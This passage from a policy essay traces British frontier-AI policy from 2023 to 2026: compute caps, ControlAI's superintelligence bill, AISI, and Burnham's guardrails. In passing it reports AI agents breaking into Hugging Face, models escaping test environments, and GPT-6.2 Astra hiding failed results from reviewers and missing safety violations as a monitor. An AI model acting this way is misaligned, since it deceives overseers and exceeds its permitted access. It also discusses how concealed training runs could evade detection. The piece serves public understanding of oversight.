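A cap might also slow the algorithmic progress that would weaken it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the measured gains between 2017 and 2023 to two innovations that help more as training runs grow. One was the move to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If companies couldn't do larger runs, they would miss some of these gains. However, the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP,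 and the conclusion depends on extrapolating to 10^23. Epoch AI also notes that models have recently improved without much growth in training compute.

Supporters of a cap increasingly want to restrict research as well. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026), who works at MIRI, thinks some limits on research would be necessary for a halt to last more than a few months. Inspectors might track researchers and interview them regularly about their work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how countries could check one another's compliance, but does not settle which research to prohibit. Restricting research this way is far more intrusive than counting FLOP, and Miotti proposed nothing like it in July 2023, when a cap appealed partly because it would leave most researchers alone. It would also fail if AI systems could do the research themselves.

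### Gains after the main run

Developers improve a model after its main training run through post-training, for example by having it practise on problems with checkable answers. Dalrymple counts post-training compute towards the cap, so a model already over the cap can never legally receive any further training, however small, without an exemption. MIRI would allow up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training on existing models, which is more practical, but those models could still become more capable.

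Neither limit covers the compute used to run a finished model. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, perform better with more of this compute. Controlling it is difficult because a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips can run on a few. Barnett suggests that reaching dangerous capabilities this way might require large clusters, which inspectors would already be watching. He would let people keep running existing models because he considers them not catastrophically dangerous. He wrote that in August 2026, before AISI's results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor on the Zero Energy range, and the assumption is harder to defend now.

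### Hidden and divided runs

Lowering the cap lets smaller computers break it. MIRI calculates that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would take 730 days to reach 10^24 FLOP. By the same arithmetic, 100 chips would take 117 days, 1,000 would take about 12 days, and 10,000 would take 28 hours.

Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can reliably spot data centres of about 10,000 H100s or more, mainly by their cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 is far too small to identify this way because its chillers are the kind found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. The 1,000-chip site could break a 10^24 cap in under a fortnight, while even a 10,000-chip site would need more than three years to break a 10^27 cap. A high cap is therefore much easier to police, but it also permits much more capable models. The satellite figure comes from one open study, and intelligence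 agencies may do better, but a government that tried hard to conceal a site might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Tracking chips is more promising than searching for buildings. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the most advanced machines for printing them, so inspectors could track new chips from the factory. Chips already sold are harder to track. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten think around a million might remain unaccounted for after further work. Scher and colleagues would require owners to move any cluster larger than 16 H100s into a monitored facility, though MIRI concedes that clusters that small probably couldn't be detected reliably.

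A developer could also spread one run across several sites or cloud providers. Dalrymple's count would include every part, but the provider checks in the MAGIC paper could miss a run if each company saw only its own share. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters and asking internet providers to look for the data traffic that such a run would produce. He acknowledges that skilled operators might disguise that traffic.

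### Ending a cap

Countries may be reluctant to accept a ban without knowing how it ends. Miotti's treaty sets no deadline, but would let an international agency lift the moratorium once the agency had compelling evidence that it could build human-level AI and superintelligence safely. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed arms-control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the whole agreement. He recommends a five-year cap, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising it. If the parties couldn't agree on those conditions, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A country eager to resume training would have an incentive to reject every proposal and refuse the extension.

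Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, roughly the shortest time in which anyone has built out a frontier data centre. This is meant to let members respond if a country outside the agreement starts to catch up, but a short notice period also makes the cap less dependable for the countries that stay.

### A cap in one country

A more basic difficulty for the taskforce was that the leading developers, most of them American, did their largest training runs outside Britain. Aguirre observes in *Keep the Future Human* that developers can generally get round a local ban by moving, and many of these companies would not have had to move. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. A British halt would have given the world much less time.

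Miotti's best reply is that some country has to go first. A British cap would have given other governments a working law to copy and shown that at least one country was willing to accept the restriction. But Britain would have given up very little by accepting it, and British officials would have gained little practice in enforcing a cap if no one in the country was attempting a training run large enough to break it.

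## What British governments did, 2023 to 2026

Rishi Sunak's government did not take up the compute cap. It put its effort into testing, diplomacy and voluntary promises from companies, none of which needed an Act of Parliament.

### Sunak's summit and the institute

The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September 2023. Two months later ministers turned its research team into a permanent body, AISI, and kept Hogarth as chair. They left the rest of its original job, building British capability and finding uses for AI in public services, to officials in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Sanchez-Graells had asked what the taskforce was for, and these decisions largely confirmed Miotti's assumption that it was for safety.

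AISI was not a regulator, however. Sunak explained why in a speech on 26 October 2023, saying he was in no rush to regulate and doubted that anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He also said that people might lose control of a superintelligence (AI that exceeds human ability in most or all domains), but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it yet. Miotti had wanted the government to talk to the public about this danger, but not to reassure them or delay regulation.

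Before the summit, the Technology Secretary asked the leading developers to publish their safety policies in nine areas, including security, testing and how they would decide whether to build a more capable model. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others did so within weeks. This request was the closest the government came in 2023 to Miotti's questionnaire, but it covered only the last of his three subjects. Ministers did not ask any company to estimate the risk of extinction or say when it expected powerful autonomous AI.

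The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration acknowledging that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. A smaller group of governments and companies agreed that governments should help test models before and after release. The agreement had no legal force, so AISI could test a model before release only if the developer let it.

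At a second summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further and promised to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. As written, this is close to Miotti's rule that a training run should end when a model fails its tests. But each company sets its own limit and judges whether its models exceed it, and a company that breaks the promise faces no penalty. Sunak called a general election on the day the summit ended.

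### Starmer's missing bill

Labour won the July 2024 election after promising in its manifesto to introduce binding rules for "the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The King's Speech that month, which sets out a government's planned legislation, repeated the intention but did not name a bill. In November the new Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, said he would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements legally binding and give AISI more independence from ministers. Binding agreements would have given pre-release tests a legal basis, which was much of what Miotti had asked for on evaluations, but Kyle did not propose a power to stop training.

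In February 2025 Kyle renamed AISI the AI Security Institute. He wanted it to concentrate on crime and national security and said it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. For Miotti's purposes, the delay to the bill mattered more than the new name. By June, ministers had put the bill off for at least a year in favour of a broader one that would also cover copyright.

A Labour writer complained in 2025 that more than a year had passed without a bill and blamed "competing priorities" (*AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, LabourList). Donald Trump's return probably contributed to the delay too, since his administration opposed AI regulation and Britain was courting American investment. The King's Speech of May 2026 again contained no AI bill, and the plan for compulsory tests lapsed.

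Backbenchers had begun to ask for more than the manifesto had promised. In December 2025, MPs held a debate on AI safety secured by the independent MP Iqbal Mohamed, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI Safety Debate* (2025). A month later, a peer asked the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban. The peer's demands, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026), did not include a limit on compute. By then, Miotti's campaign had also made superintelligence its main subject.

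### From a compute cap to a ban on superintelligence

After leaving Conjecture, Miotti ran ControlAI, and in October 2024 he and several colleagues published *A Narrow Path*. *A Narrow Path* aimed first to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It would have banned AI systems that improve other AI systems and systems that can break out of their environment. It kept compute limits, at the higher levels that Koopmanschap and Barten list, but as one of several means of preventing superintelligence. In July 2023 Miotti's most ambitious demand had been the upper compute threshold, and the word "superintelligence" had played little part in his proposals.

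ControlAI took the new demand to Parliament. The Labour MP Alex Sobel wrote that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians who regarded superintelligence as a national security threat and supported ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI. He also proposed what ControlAI calls an "AI kill switch" amendment. Miotti had used the same phrase in *Taking control*.

Sobel, an MP, introduced a bill on superintelligent AI in the House of Commons in 2026. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI, which Miotti directed, drew it up. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent systems and establish "monitoring and control powers". Miotti's 2023 post is not known to have led to anything comparable.

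Demanding a ban on superintelligence instead of a compute cap had clear advantages. A ban wouldn't weaken as algorithms improved, and it wouldn't restrict harmless large models. It was also much easier to explain to voters and MPs than a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

A ban on superintelligence lacks the main advantage of a compute cap, which is that compute can be calculated before a training run. Nobody can calculate in advance whether the finished model will be superintelligent. According to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*, the amendment defines superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". Models had already got out of test environments by the summer of 2026, so lawyers could dispute whether they met the second condition, while the third depends as much on how governments react as on the model. An inspector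 would have to rely on evaluations, which Miotti distrusted, or use an indirect measure such as compute. *A Narrow Path* combined a ban with compute limits, probably for this reason.

### The Sobel bill and Burnham's refusal

Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister in July 2026. He abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved its science and innovation work to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, now belonged to both that department and the Cabinet Office, and attended cabinet.

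Almost immediately, he had to defend the voluntary system. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to him on 4 September about the OpenAI agents that had broken into Hugging Face in July. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked what companies had to report after such an incident and whether voluntary commitments were still enough. She also objected that Matt Clifford, who had advised ministers on the original taskforce, was taking a global lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing a public research agency.

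Sobel introduced his bill four days later under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech proposing a new law. Figueiredo (2026), in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*, reported the same day that ministers would not support a ban but were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. Without government support the bill had little chance, because backbenchers' bills seldom get enough parliamentary time to become law.

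On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to change his mind, in a letter published by ControlAI. The signatories came from parties that usually disagree, and included 15 former ministers, Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service, John McDonnell, from the Labour left, and Zac Goldsmith, a former Conservative minister. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, to seek an international agreement through "a coalition of the willing". The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The bill's second reading was due on 13 November.

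Burnham was more receptive to the international request. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported that by 22 September Burnham was offering Britain as an honest broker for a global AI agreement. The letter may not have been the reason, since he would have needed a subject for the G20 presidency anyway and AI was in the news almost every day.

### The October measures

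On 12 October the government announced its own measures in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). It planned to extend two pilots in which frontier models had helped find and fix more than 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems. Officials would also prepare for a serious incident involving AI agents, which could spread faster than the emergencies governments normally plan for. They would support AI verification, a new field that develops ways to check developers' claims about how they trained and tested a system.

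The legal proposals were more tentative. Ministers would "explore" using the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill and its wider regime to protect essential services from AI risks, including the loss of human control, and would look at how to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. The bill already covers data centres, so it could give the state some legal power over the buildings where companies train and run models. But its provisions for data centres are about protecting them from attack. It neither requires owners to disclose what they are training nor limits the size of training runs.

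Narayan (2026), in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, compared the present with 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. He argued that earlier laws to protect child workers had achieved little because the state could not enforce them, so expert institutions mattered as much as legislation. This is a good argument for AISI, which has more than a hundred technical experts, but also for Miotti, because the Factory Act gave the inspectors a legal right to enter the mills and AISI has no such right over AI companies.

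Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". On the same day, the AI Security Institute (AISI) said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". The two positions are compatible, since Parliament, not AISI, makes the law, but they left companies with little to fear from regulation in the near future. Breese's *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (2026) had described a government that could not agree how far its rules should go or which risks they should cover.

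Taylor (2026) wrote in *The UK's AI Security Institute* that AISI keeps Britain in touch with American and Chinese developments but has to be careful as calls for regulation grow. Because companies give it access to their models voluntarily, AISI has an obvious reason not to sound like a regulator. If the law guaranteed that access, AISI could be blunter, although companies might then tell it less than they do now.

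Narayan also told companies, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system", which leaves open whether they may train it. On the same day, AISI acknowledged that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. Miotti had wanted authority over training in 2023 for that reason.

### "Humans must remain in control"

Seven weeks later, on 30 November, Burnham spoke in much stronger terms to the Liaison Committee, a panel of senior MPs. A few days earlier, a cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline, and he said AI tools had enabled it. He also had a new letter from AISI, which he asked the institute to publish that afternoon.

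AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Their main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human involvement. They thought this had come much closer in recent months. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), they believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but said they "remain highly uncertain".

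Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*, gives some of their evidence. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it paid its human researchers, not counting shares. If AI systems do more of the research, developers will want them to check more of it too, but AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra were discouraging. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When it acted as a reviewer, it missed known safety violations in 19% of transcripts, and in 51% when it could also see the chain of thought, the written reasoning behind the behaviour. In 85% of runs, it suspected that it was being tested.

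In 2026, De Zoete and Burnikell told Burnham that there were "no known methods" for making a model consistently act as its developers intend. In July 2023, when the point was still contested, Miotti had asked the taskforce to tell the public much the same thing. The 2026 statement came from the government's own testers, who had three years of results to support it.

Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails on which Burnham wants international agreement:

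- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first three overlap with what Miotti wanted from audits, company disclosures and the power to halt a training run. But they are principles for negotiation, and each could be read in very different ways. "Step in" might mean that a company's engineer can switch off an agent, or that a government can stop the company. Burnham set no compute threshold and did not endorse a ban.

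He also created a cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. The government's £500 million of new money comes on top of £200 million from the last spending review. It pays for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, so it is not an AISI budget.

Burnham had phoned Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind two days before the hearing. He asked what they were seeing in their own research, how concerned they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do. Miotti's questionnaire contains very similar questions, but he would have posted the answers on a public website every month.

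Burnham hopes to sign the agreement, the "Manchester Compact", when he hosts the G20 summit in November 2027, though he admitted that the world could not wait until then to act. The more serious difficulty is the United States, where most of the leading developers are based. ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump has dismissed international guardrails, and that the American counterpart to AISI gets about $10 million a year, around an eighth of AISI's budget. G20 leaders normally act by consensus, and a text that Trump would sign may be too weak to restrain anyone. An agreement without the United States would not cover most of the leading developers.

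AISI was also due to publish proposals for international standards before a G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December, and the government planned to release a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December. Barker (2026), in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, reported on 2 December that Narayan had advised people to open a second bank account in case of cyberattacks.

### Resemblance and influence

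Several of these policies resemble proposals in the 2023 post, but there is no good evidence that the post caused any of them. Before Miotti wrote it, Sunak had already announced the summit and the companies had promised access to their models. Clark had recommended the emphasis on evaluations. In 2026 ministers had newer reasons to act. Narayan pointed to the predictions that companies and their employees had been making in recent weeks, and Burnham pointed to the cyberattack and AISI's letter.

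Miotti's influence on Parliament is easier to establish, because ControlAI drafted the Sobel bill and published the letter supporting it. This may have added to the pressure on ministers, but they refused the group's central demand. The summer's incidents could have led them to adopt the measures they chose instead, even without a campaign.

The table compares each recommendation with the position in early December 2026.

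| Recommendation in July 2023 | Outcome | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Brief MPs, peers and officials on AI risk | In part | Governments published risk assessments, and AISI briefed the prime minister; much of the lobbying of MPs came from ControlAI |
| Publish a bulletin every fortnight or month | In part | AISI publishes frequent research and a trends report, but no regular bulletin of this kind |
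| Build a public dashboard at ai.gov.uk | Not done | The address went to a government team that builds AI tools for public services |
| Question companies on extinction risk, timelines and safety plans | In part, voluntarily | Companies published safety plans in 2023; ministers did not require the other two answers |
| Tell the public that no one knows how to control advanced AI | Done, late | AISI and Burnham did so in November 2026 |
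| Advise other governments and help them set up taskforces | Done | AISI works with a network of similar institutes abroad |
| Create a "CERN for AI" that takes research away from companies | Not done | Companies still do the research |
| Test models during development and before release | In part, voluntarily | AISI tests many models before release, including some checkpoints |
| Audit and inspect AI companies by law | Not done | Independent checking is one of Burnham's four guardrails |
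| Register large training runs and check them against cloud records | Not done | The October measures concern incidents, not the size of runs |
| Terminate runs that fail evaluations | Not done | Companies made a voluntary promise in Seoul and set their own limits |
| Set a Frontier Threshold for oversight | Not done | Britain has no compute threshold |
| Set a Horizon Threshold for prohibition | Not done | The government also refused to back a ban on superintelligence |
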